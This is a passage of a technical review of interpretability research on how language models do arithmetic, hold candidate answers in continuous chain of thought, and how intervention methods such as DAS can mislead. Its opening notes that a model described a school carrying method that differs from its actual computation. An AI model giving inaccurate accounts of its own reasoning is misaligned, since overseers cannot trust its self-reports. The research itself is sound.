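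"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the same features were active when the model calculated 36 + 59. Asked how it got its answer, the model instead described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence about which quantities its layers represent.

The replacement model is imperfect, and the researchers say their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their account of addition is also based mainly on individual examples, although they examined when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

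*Modular Arithmetic* found a different arrangement in other models, with separate groups of feed-forward neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Intervening on one group changed the predicted digit at that position. If the groups worked completely independently, however, 36 + 59 would come out as 85, because the tens group would add 3 and 5 without the carry from 6 + 9. An estimate of the sum's size avoids this problem because it already makes 95 more likely than 85.

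### The ordinary sum behind a month

A network answering "what month is six months after August?" could plausibly compute either of two intermediate quantities. It could add around the 12-month cycle and get 2, for February, directly, or it could compute the ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert it to 2. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the ordinary sum, and that it does so for weekdays and hours as well.

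The first experiments used DAS at the last position of the prompt. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, swaps of the starting month and of the number of months to add each succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the result reached 100 percent. The feed-forward network had therefore combined the two inputs. GPT-2 small shows no clear step like this.

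For "six months after August", the layer could hold either the ordinary sum, 14, or the position in the cycle, 2, since both lead to February. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues took the relevant subspace from a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt, where the model should output whichever number the layer holds. The model gave the ordinary sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It also gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

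Swaps in the other direction also worked. Inserting the subspace from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40 percent of the time. Even when the model got a month question wrong, inserting the subspace from that question into an addition prompt gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so the model had often computed the sum but failed to convert it into a month.

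The sum itself is spread over several parts. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalized helix and add by manipulating it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number n lies at an angle of

$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

on the circle with period T. The number 14 is therefore at the same point as 4 on the circle with period 10, and at the same point as every other even number on the circle with period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by an interpretability company involved in it, explains that the layer solves a separate small addition for each circle. For 6 + 8, the results include 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10.

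The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all sums up to 100 by itself. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees for period 10 and 180 degrees for period 2, so small errors matter much less on the circles with shorter periods. The circles with longer periods can thus give the sum's rough size while those with shorter periods give its exact remainder, much like the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Feucht and colleagues disabled just the two neurons for period 2, probability moved to neighboring answers, which have the wrong parity.

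These two neurons belong to a set of 28 in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's feed-forward neurons. The 28 form separate clusters for the different periods. Disabling all of them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

The evidence that later layers use these circles is less complete. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the answer by adjusting them directly. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The study covers only one model and does not explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

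Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B shows that a quantity can pass the swap test even if the network stores it in several parts. The best-scoring subspaces had 8 or 16 dimensions, which was enough to include all the relevant circles. If GPT-2 small stored X+Y in parts, the 64 or more dimensions available to DAS would probably be enough to include all the parts too, so storage in parts would not by itself explain the partial scores.

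Several mechanisms contributing to the same answer could explain outputs that no causal model predicts, if the network computes some parts of the sum earlier than others. Suppose layer 7 has already computed the last digit of X+Y+Z, but later layers still estimate the sum's size from X+Y and Z. With (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 5) as the source, replacing the base's X+Y with the source's would move the estimated size to about 20 while leaving the last digit at 4. The network would answer 24, which none of the seven causal models predicts for this pair.

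## Several candidate values held for a single input

In the list task, several mechanisms each computed a different quantity and contributed to the same answer. A layer could also hold several candidate values of one quantity. For 4 + 2 + 8, it might give some weight to 5, 6 and 7 as values of X+Y, with the most on 6, and later layers would select one. This would be simultaneous representation in the strict sense, where several candidates are active for one input at one step.

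### Reading candidates and testing them

Suppose a network is asked for the first letter of a banana's color. A middle layer assigns weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to yellow, brown and green, and the network then gives the letters y, b and g the same probabilities. It may have computed a letter from each color in parallel, or it may have linked "banana" directly to both "brown" and "b", without using the color to get the letter. To find out, a researcher could remove only "brown" from the layer. If the network gets each letter from its color, the probability of b should drop to almost nothing, while y and g should rise to about 0.88 and 0.12.

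Averages can also mislead, as in the list task. An even split between Spain and Italy could come from a layer that fully supports Spain on half of the questions and Italy on the other half. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, can distinguish this from an even split on every question. Let $p_i$ be the distribution over candidates on input $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all $n$ inputs. Then

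$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first term on the right is the spread within single inputs. The second term measures how much the distributions differ between inputs, and it is zero if they are all the same. In the example with Spain and Italy, the entropy of the average is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it comes from the second term. A researcher who wants to show that single inputs have several candidates should therefore calculate the entropy for each input before averaging.

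### Two-step questions about birthplaces

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argued that language models answer two-step questions by working on several intermediate answers in parallel. They used 6,547 questions of 14 types about celebrities' birthplaces, such as questions asking for the capital of a named person's birthplace. The intermediate answer to each question is one of 117 countries. They tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

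The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer at the last position of the prompt, which gave every country a score. They then used linear regression on the 117 country scores to predict the network's final scores for the possible answers. Country scores taken two-thirds of the way through the network explained, on average, more than half of the variance in the final scores. This share varied widely by question type. In Llama-2-13B, it was 86 percent for telephone calling codes and 22 percent for the Russian names of countries. The share was below 50 percent for 18 of the 56 combinations of model and question type.

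The regression is evidence that the intermediate answer and the final answer are related, but it would fit just as well if the network always committed to one country. Suppose that on every question exactly one country has a score of 1 and the other 116 have a score of 0. A linear map that sends each country to its capital would then predict the final answer perfectly.

Another analysis tests the claim of parallel reasoning more directly. For each question, Shalev and colleagues ranked the countries by their scores in a middle layer and looked up the final score of each country's corresponding answer. They averaged both sets of scores across questions at each rank, then compared the order of the top ten. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the rank correlation was 0.9 or higher in 33 of the 56 combinations and negative in seven.

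This averaging can make the network appear to hold several answers at once. Suppose the network represents only one country per question, and the logit lens ranks that country first on 60 percent of questions, second on 30 percent and third on 10 percent. The average final scores would then fall from the first rank to the third, in the same order as the country scores, even though only one final answer was active on each question.

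The banana question avoids this problem because it is a single prompt. In Llama-2-13B, colors with higher scores at layer 25 tended to have letters with higher scores at the last layer. Shalev and colleagues argue that this match in order would be hard to explain if the two sets of scores were independent. But both sets could still have a common cause, because a network that associates bananas more with yellow than with brown might also associate them more with y than with b.

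The regression, fitted only on questions about real celebrities, also explained on average more than 30 percent of the variance for 100 made-up people. This makes it less likely that the regression only picks up memorized facts about particular people. But an invented name can still suggest a country, and a network could represent only that country, as firmly as it would a real birthplace.

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality directly. They did set the activations at every position except the last to zero, one layer at a time. In Llama-2-13B, doing this at layer 25 or later had little effect on the answer, so the step from country to final answer seems to take place at the last position. A test of parallel reasoning would need to remove individual countries, which they did not do.

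### Many search paths in one vector

Language models often do better on multi-step problems if they write out the steps, a practice called chain of thought. The model has to pick one token before it can write the next. In continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds a vector, usually the output of its last layer, back in as its next input, and repeats this several times before it answers. Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts or latent thoughts. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known method.

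A vector does not have to stand for a single word, so it could in principle hold several alternatives at once, which researchers in this area call superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could help with graph search. The input lists one-way connections between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, and the model must identify which destination is reachable.

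Suppose the connections are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G, and the question is whether A leads to F or to G. A model that writes out its path has to choose B or C first. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. A continuous thought can follow both branches. In a simple version of the idea, each node $v$ has its own direction $u_v$, at right angles to all the others, and the thought after $c$ steps is

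$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes that A can reach in at most $c$ steps. At each step, attention finds every connection that starts at a node already in the vector and adds the node at its other end.

| Step | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

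After three steps, the vector has a weight of 0.41 along F and zero along G, so the answer is F.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve this task in D continuous steps, where D is the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. The best known result for written steps with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes, but nobody has shown that written steps cannot do better. The proof gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at right angles to all the others. This is easy with a few dozen tokens but impossible for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions.

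Whether such a vector contains several candidates depends on the causal model. If the variable is "the next node on the path", B and C are both candidate values after the first step. If it is "the set of nodes reachable so far", the vector holds exactly one value.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the task. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts did better than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. They report that the two-layer model's thoughts contained several plausible nodes, even though they had trained it only on the best path.

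### Mixed tokens in ordinary language models

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested for superposition in ordinary language models, pretrained models fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts, and small models trained from scratch. It found signs of superposition only in the models trained from scratch.

For ordinary models, the researchers used Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. Instead of choosing one token, it feeds back a weighted average of the vectors for the most likely tokens. At every fiftieth step, they replaced this average with the vector for the single most likely token and compared the activations produced by the two inputs. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

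This is less surprising given that the averages typically contained little besides one token. Their weights had a mean entropy of 0.18, the same as that of a mix of about 96 percent one token and 4 percent another. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tried giving 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, but the middle layers still ended up close to the state for a single token. Mixing three tokens equally did affect QwQ-32B's results on a set of math problems. Its accuracy was 94.0 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for ordinary decoding, and its solutions were about a quarter longer.

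The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches models to commit to one token. Early in Pythia-1B's training, equal mixtures of tokens gave a spread-out distribution at the last layer, but later in training the distribution was much narrower. Mixing tokens also seems unlikely ever to amount to parallel reasoning, since many of the mixtures combined tokens such as "(" and "{", which differ in how the next symbol is written rather than in how the problem is solved.

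### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

For the fine-tuned models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut and ProsQA, a graph-search task written in words. A typical question lists facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The models trained from scratch used a simplified version with a 40-token vocabulary. The table gives accuracy with the continuous thoughts and after they are removed.

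| Model | Training | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers | from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers | from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers | from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers | from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

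The fine-tuned models' performance depended little on their thoughts. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the thoughts in GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first step, with no sign of a search moving through the graph. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then carries it through the thoughts.

The two-layer models trained from scratch behaved differently. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the most probability, but wrong neighbors kept a considerable share. These figures are averages over many questions, so the models could in principle have put nearly all the probability on one node for each question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' entropy measurements make this less likely, because entropy on individual examples was higher at the continuous thoughts than at written steps. It would have been close to zero if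 nearly all the probability had been on one node each time.

The wrong neighbors may still appear either because the model is searching both branches or because it is uncertain which neighbor comes next. One could test this in the small graph above by removing B from the first thought. If D then disappears from the second, the model was using B to continue the search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the thoughts together, which shows that the model needs the thoughts but not that it needs the wrong candidates in them.

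The large drop in accuracy after removing the thoughts probably overstates how much they contribute. Random guessing between the two destinations would be right half the time, so at 13.8 percent accuracy the model must often have named some other node. This may be because of its training, which taught it to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. It had never learned to give the final answer without any thoughts.

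This difference in training also makes it harder to attribute the fine-tuned models' shortcut to pretraining. The 12-layer model trained from scratch is as deep and wide as GPT-2, so size alone does not explain the shortcut. But the two models differ in vocabulary, task version and what they were trained to predict, as well as in pretraining. Small models that first learned to write out the steps and then switched to continuous thoughts still showed superposition, which suggests that training on written tokens does not by itself prevent it.

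Depth also seems to matter, though the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text says that greater depth does not lead to shortcuts, but the appendix reports that when training is repeated with different random seeds, the gap between accuracy with and without thoughts shrinks substantially at 8 and 12 layers, and the final answer appears early in these deeper models. One of the three four-layer models also reached 61.8 percent accuracy without its thoughts. The evidence for superposition therefore comes mainly from the shallowest models.

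Width helped much more than depth. At about 15 million parameters, a model with 2 layers and 768 dimensions reached 96 percent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72 percent. No model with 64 or fewer dimensions did better than 68 percent. This fits the theory fairly well, because the construction by Zhu and colleagues divides each vector into three blocks, each with at least one dimension per token, plus a block for position, so a 40-token vocabulary needs more than 120 dimensions.

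### Competition between yes and no

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, followed two candidate answers through six continuous thoughts. They used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. They tested Coconut and CODI, a method that trains continuous thoughts to match the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. They applied each method to GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B. They sampled several answers to each question and kept only the questions that received both a yes and a no.

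Their superposition score at step $t$ is the support for the weaker answer:

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_Y(t),\, p_N(t)\big)$$

Superposition is 0 if the model has fully committed to one answer and 0.5 if the two answers have equal support. Li, Bai and colleagues measured this support in two ways, with conflicting results. When they had the model score each answer in its usual answer format, superposition was low at every step. When they used a probe on the thought itself, superposition was much higher and fell clearly only at the last step. They conclude that the output leans toward one answer early, while the internal state keeps the alternative available for longer.

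The probe results may have a simpler explanation. A score of 0.5 can mean either that a thought strongly supports both answers or that it contains no information about them. According to the paper's appendix, the probe is a small classifier trained to predict which answer the model will give, so it should give yes and no about equal probability when a thought contains no information about the answer. The drop at the last step could then mark where information about the answer first appears, rather than where one of two candidates is ruled out.

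Li, Bai and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave different answers in different runs, so even a reliable score would be weak evidence about questions the model always answers the same way.

They also set single thoughts to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. The rate reached 10 to 20 percent or more for several models on arithmetic word problems, and mostly stayed below 10 percent on commonsense questions. Individual thoughts therefore affect some answers, but this test does not show whether they represent one candidate or several.

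### The same pattern without feedback

If a search-like pattern comes from feeding thought vectors back into the model, it should disappear when the feedback is removed. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) tested this with versions of GPT-2 small trained on ProsQA and on arithmetic word problems. One control kept Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back vectors with learned tokens that were the same for every question. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages.

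Earlier work had measured how much probability the model gives, after n thoughts, to nodes n steps from the start. Coconut put more and more probability on nodes that lead to the destination, as expected. The control without feedback showed the same pattern, and the control with a mixed-up training schedule showed the reverse. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback.

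This alone does not rule out superposition, since a model without feedback could also hold several nodes in one vector. But Aswal and colleagues found that the total probability on all the candidate nodes was almost the same as the probability on the correct ones alone. They point out that superposition would require the model to hold incorrect candidates too.

| Model | Graph search, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
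|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| No feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Removing the thoughts made almost no difference to Coconut on graph search, which closely matches what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question and inserted the thoughts from another question with a different answer. On graph search, this did not shift the model toward the other question's answer, but it had a strong effect on arithmetic in both Coconut and CODI.

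They nevertheless object to calling the thoughts unused. They found the directions in each thought that the answer was most sensitive to and amplified them by up to 100 times. On graph search, this changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. But such extreme changes can put a model in a state it never normally reaches, so this is better evidence that thoughts could influence the answer than that they usually do.

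Superposition requires thoughts that both hold several candidates and affect the answer, and these models did not show the two together. The thoughts barely affected the answer on graph search, where the case for several candidates had seemed strongest. They often mattered on arithmetic, but the logit lens rarely showed more than one intermediate result in them.

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on several valid chains of reasoning for the same question. A model that can hold several paths at once might have benefited from the extra chains.

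The 2026 studies agree less about what the thoughts of a fine-tuned model contain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the final answer from the first step onward, while Aswal and colleagues found probability moving outward through the graph. The difference may come from how they measured. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts directly and compared all the nodes in the graph. Aswal and colleagues stopped the model after a given number of thoughts, added the word "Every" and examined how it would continue in writing. Coconut replaces written steps with thoughts one at a time during training, so the model has been trained to continue from exactly this point. It could therefore name the right next node even if its thoughts already contained the final answer.

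## Quantities that can be read from a layer or written into it but are not used

Several studies of continuous thoughts read candidates from a vector without showing that the network used them. The same problem can arise at any layer of a transformer, because a layer may contain a quantity that no later layer uses. Swapping in a different value may also change the answer through a route that the network does not normally take.

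### Decodable quantities in a digit task

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number after converting it to another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. The correct answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are 16¹ = 16, then 255/16 ≈ 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 = 15. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from the training data.

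Darade and Thorat trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict each intermediate quantity that the formula suggests. As a baseline, they also predicted the quantities directly from N, B and D. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
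| $B^D$ | position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| the answer | output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

D comes last in the prompt, so attention can bring information about N and B to D's position. The quantities also appear in the order the formula needs them. Someone with only these results would probably conclude that the networks carry out the formula step by step.

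But probes could also predict the intermediate quantities fairly well from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98 percent of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for $B^D$, but at most 33 percent for the two quotients.

Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions use from the position of D. Blocking attention between them in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35 percent. The information the output positions need therefore arrives before layer 4. It could still include the quotients, which probes could already decode in the early layers.

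The decisive test replaced what the output positions receive from D's position with what they would receive from the same position in another prompt, the donor, while the rest of the network processed the original prompt. If the network used a quotient from D's position, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer.

| What differs in the donor | Original prompt's answer | Donor's answer |
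|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions use D's position only to identify D. A search for a small sufficient circuit gave a similar result. The circuit it found kept about 20 percent of the attention connections, had 93 percent accuracy, and carried N, B and D to the output positions mostly by separate routes.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the networks may still compute a quotient there. They explain the unused quotients by pointing out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights that help combine the three numbers at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a side effect.

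An unused quantity cannot by itself explain the partial scores in GPT-2 small. If no later layer used X+Y, swapping it would not change the output, and its IIA would be at the chance level of 6.7 percent. But an unused record of X+Y can make a swap succeed if the search links that record to something that affects the output.

### A swap that works through an inactive direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They illustrated it with a three-neuron network that copies its input, and the same construction works for addition. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and Z is stored elsewhere:

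- neuron 1 = X+Y, which later layers use
- neuron 2 = X+Y, which later layers ignore
- neuron 3 = 0 on every input, although later layers would add twice its value to the answer

The output is therefore neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 3 + Z. For the usual base (4, 2, 8) and source (3, 9, 7), the causal model for X+Y predicts 20.

| What is swapped | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
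| nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| neuron 1 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| neuron 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| neuron 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| the direction midway between neurons 2 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| neurons 2 and 3 together | 6 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

Neuron 2 differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, while neuron 3 stays constant but would affect the output if it changed. A swap along the direction midway between them spreads the difference in neuron 2 equally over both neurons. This activates neuron 3 and produces the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, even though neuron 1, which normally carries X+Y, does not change.

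Swapping neurons 2 and 3 together reveals the problem, because the effect disappears. Testing on new inputs would not reveal it, because neuron 2 contains X+Y on those too. Removing the midway direction from the layer would not reveal it either, because that also activates neuron 3.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the task described earlier, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. DAS identified a direction inside a feed-forward network that seemed to carry the order of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this network contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect when models recalled facts, and argue that it should be common in feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so changes to the neurons along at least 2,304 directions don't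 affect its output.

They also used DAS successfully in the same name task, finding a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of how it influenced the output. They argue that swaps in the residual stream, where Pîslar and colleagues searched, are less prone to this illusion.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such swaps can work in this way but regard the results as facts about distributed representations rather than illusions.

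Wu and colleagues also object to the test for an illusion. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that later weights use and a part that they don't, then swap along only the used part. If the effect becomes much smaller, they count the original direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the neuron that the small network uses, which corresponds to neuron 1 in the table. Its used part is (0.2, 0, 0.4), and swapping along that part changes the output by 1.2 instead of 6, so the test would reject the correct neuron.

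However, this result holds only if (0.2, 0, 0.4) keeps its original length. The formula for a swap requires a direction of length one, and once the direction is rescaled to that length, the same swap changes the output by the full 6. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the correct neuron look even worse, but the calculation shows the opposite. The network is also a poor example for settling the dispute because its later weights respond to only one direction, so with rescaling, every direction that has any effect would pass, including the midway one.

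They also argue more generally, without relying on that calculation, that a genuine representation will usually lie partly in directions that later weights ignore. A layer's activations normally vary in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the ignored ones. Finding that a representation lies partly in ignored directions therefore does not show that it is false.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far a swap moved the network's preference between the two names. The feed-forward directions had an IIA of only 0.0 to 4.2 percent, while the network solved 91.6 percent of the ordinary examples. Wu and colleagues take these low scores to mean that the search found nothing relevant.

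Both sides mention that, since $x = x - x + x$, the small network can also be described as holding two additional copies of its input whose effects cancel. In this description, the swap changes only one of those copies. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many feed-forward networks would contain canceling pairs. A pathway that is inactive on all 1,000 inputs cannot be what layer 7 uses to add three numbers, though researchers who only want to control the output may not care which description is right.

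### Parasite features

The unused neuron in the example above contained the right quantity, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can also link unrelated quantities. A parasite feature requires one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output in the desired way. The network may use both directions, as long as it does not use the first to control the second.

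Sutter and colleagues showed this with a deliberately absurd causal model in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but it represents the subject's gender and has a direction that makes plural verbs more likely. By searching for a way to link the two, they found swaps of gender that strongly changed whether the verb was singular or plural.

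The search was slightly more flexible than standard DAS because it could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates after rotating the activations. Rotation alone had a much weaker effect. Sutter and colleagues prove that suitable linear maps exist under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least $2\delta_d$ apart along the separating direction, and the map multiplies this difference by $\alpha$ before adding it to the steering direction. The swap must then meet two requirements.

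- Between groups, it must push even the most distant state past the threshold where the output changes. This holds if $2\alpha\delta_d > m + \delta_s$, where $m$ is the largest normal value along the steering direction and $\delta_s$ is the threshold.
- Within a group, it must not change the output. This holds if $\alpha w < g$, where $w$ is the spread of the group along the separating direction and $g$ is the smallest distance between a normal state and the threshold.

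A suitable $\alpha$ exists whenever

$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{m+\delta_s}{2\delta_d}$$

so tight, well-separated groups make parasite features easy to construct. Nothing in the condition requires the network to connect the two directions.

Pure rotations are more limited. If the separating and steering directions are at right angles, a swap can transfer at most half the difference from one to the other, as with neurons 2 and 3. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

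The second example is more worrying because the causal model is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it computes whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. If a swap removes the carry from 27 + 64 = 91, the answer should be 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this change, but the more flexible maps could.

Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane the search had found. Inputs with and without a carry lay in different places, but both in a region where moving an activation left the answer unchanged. The answer changed by 10 only when an activation was moved along the plane's other diagonal. This resembles neurons 2 and 3, where swapping both together had no effect. In contrast, for a genuine feature (the subject's grammatical number, which controls the verb's), each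 input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

Removing the whole plane reduced addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10. They caution that networks sometimes compensate for removed parts, and that finding a parasite feature does not prove the network has no real carry, since it might represent one nonlinearly.

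Parasite features could help explain why Y+Z and X+Z reached intermediate scores in GPT-2 small. Pîslar and colleagues searched all six token positions together, and the positions of X, Y and Z may still contain those numbers after later layers have stopped using them. Their search could have linked these unused numbers to a direction at the equals sign that changes the answer. However, they used pure rotations, and a successful swap has to shift the answer by the correct amount, not just switch between singular and plural.

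As a control, the researchers could stop the equals sign from attending to the number positions after the layer under test. If the network still added correctly, anything left at those positions would be unused, and the researchers could repeat DAS at the equals sign alone.

### Activations outside their normal range

In the three-neuron example, the successful swap gave neuron 3 a value of 3, although its value is 0 on every ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often interventions create such abnormal states, and when this matters, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

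A swap can push a layer's activations outside their normal range even if each value it sets is normal by itself. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem. They also compared normal and altered activations for three common methods, including a form of DAS, and all three produced a clear shift.

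The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. They might, for example, respond only to whether a value is positive, not to its exact size. Whether the shift is harmless also depends on the claim, since a researcher who says only that a direction controls the output can tolerate a larger shift than one who wants to explain each intermediate step.

A shift is harmful to claims about the normal mechanism if it activates something that ordinary inputs do not. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input values and a unit that computes

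$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Inputs of class A have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. To turn a B input into an A input, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network classifies the result as A, as intended, but only because of a unit that no real A input activates.

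An abnormal state can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of this network, the same change produces the intended class in some contexts and a third class in others, so testing only in the first kind of context would make the intervention look safe.

To keep swaps closer to normal activations, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. They collect ordinary inputs that already have the values the swap should produce, average their activations, and penalize the search for moving away from this average. If $\hat h$ is the activation after the swap and $\bar h$ is the average, the penalty is

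$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - \bar h \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, \bar h)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the shift without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, training on a modified penalty alone reduced the distance between normal and altered activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99 percent in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller shift reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

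Abnormal states could lower or raise the scores in GPT-2 small. To check for them, researchers could take a swap that should give X+Y = 12 and Z = 8 and compare the resulting activation with that of each of the nine ordinary inputs that have these values, from (2, 10, 8) to (10, 2, 8). Comparing it with their average would be worse, because if the layer still keeps X and Y separately, the average may itself be a state that no input produces.

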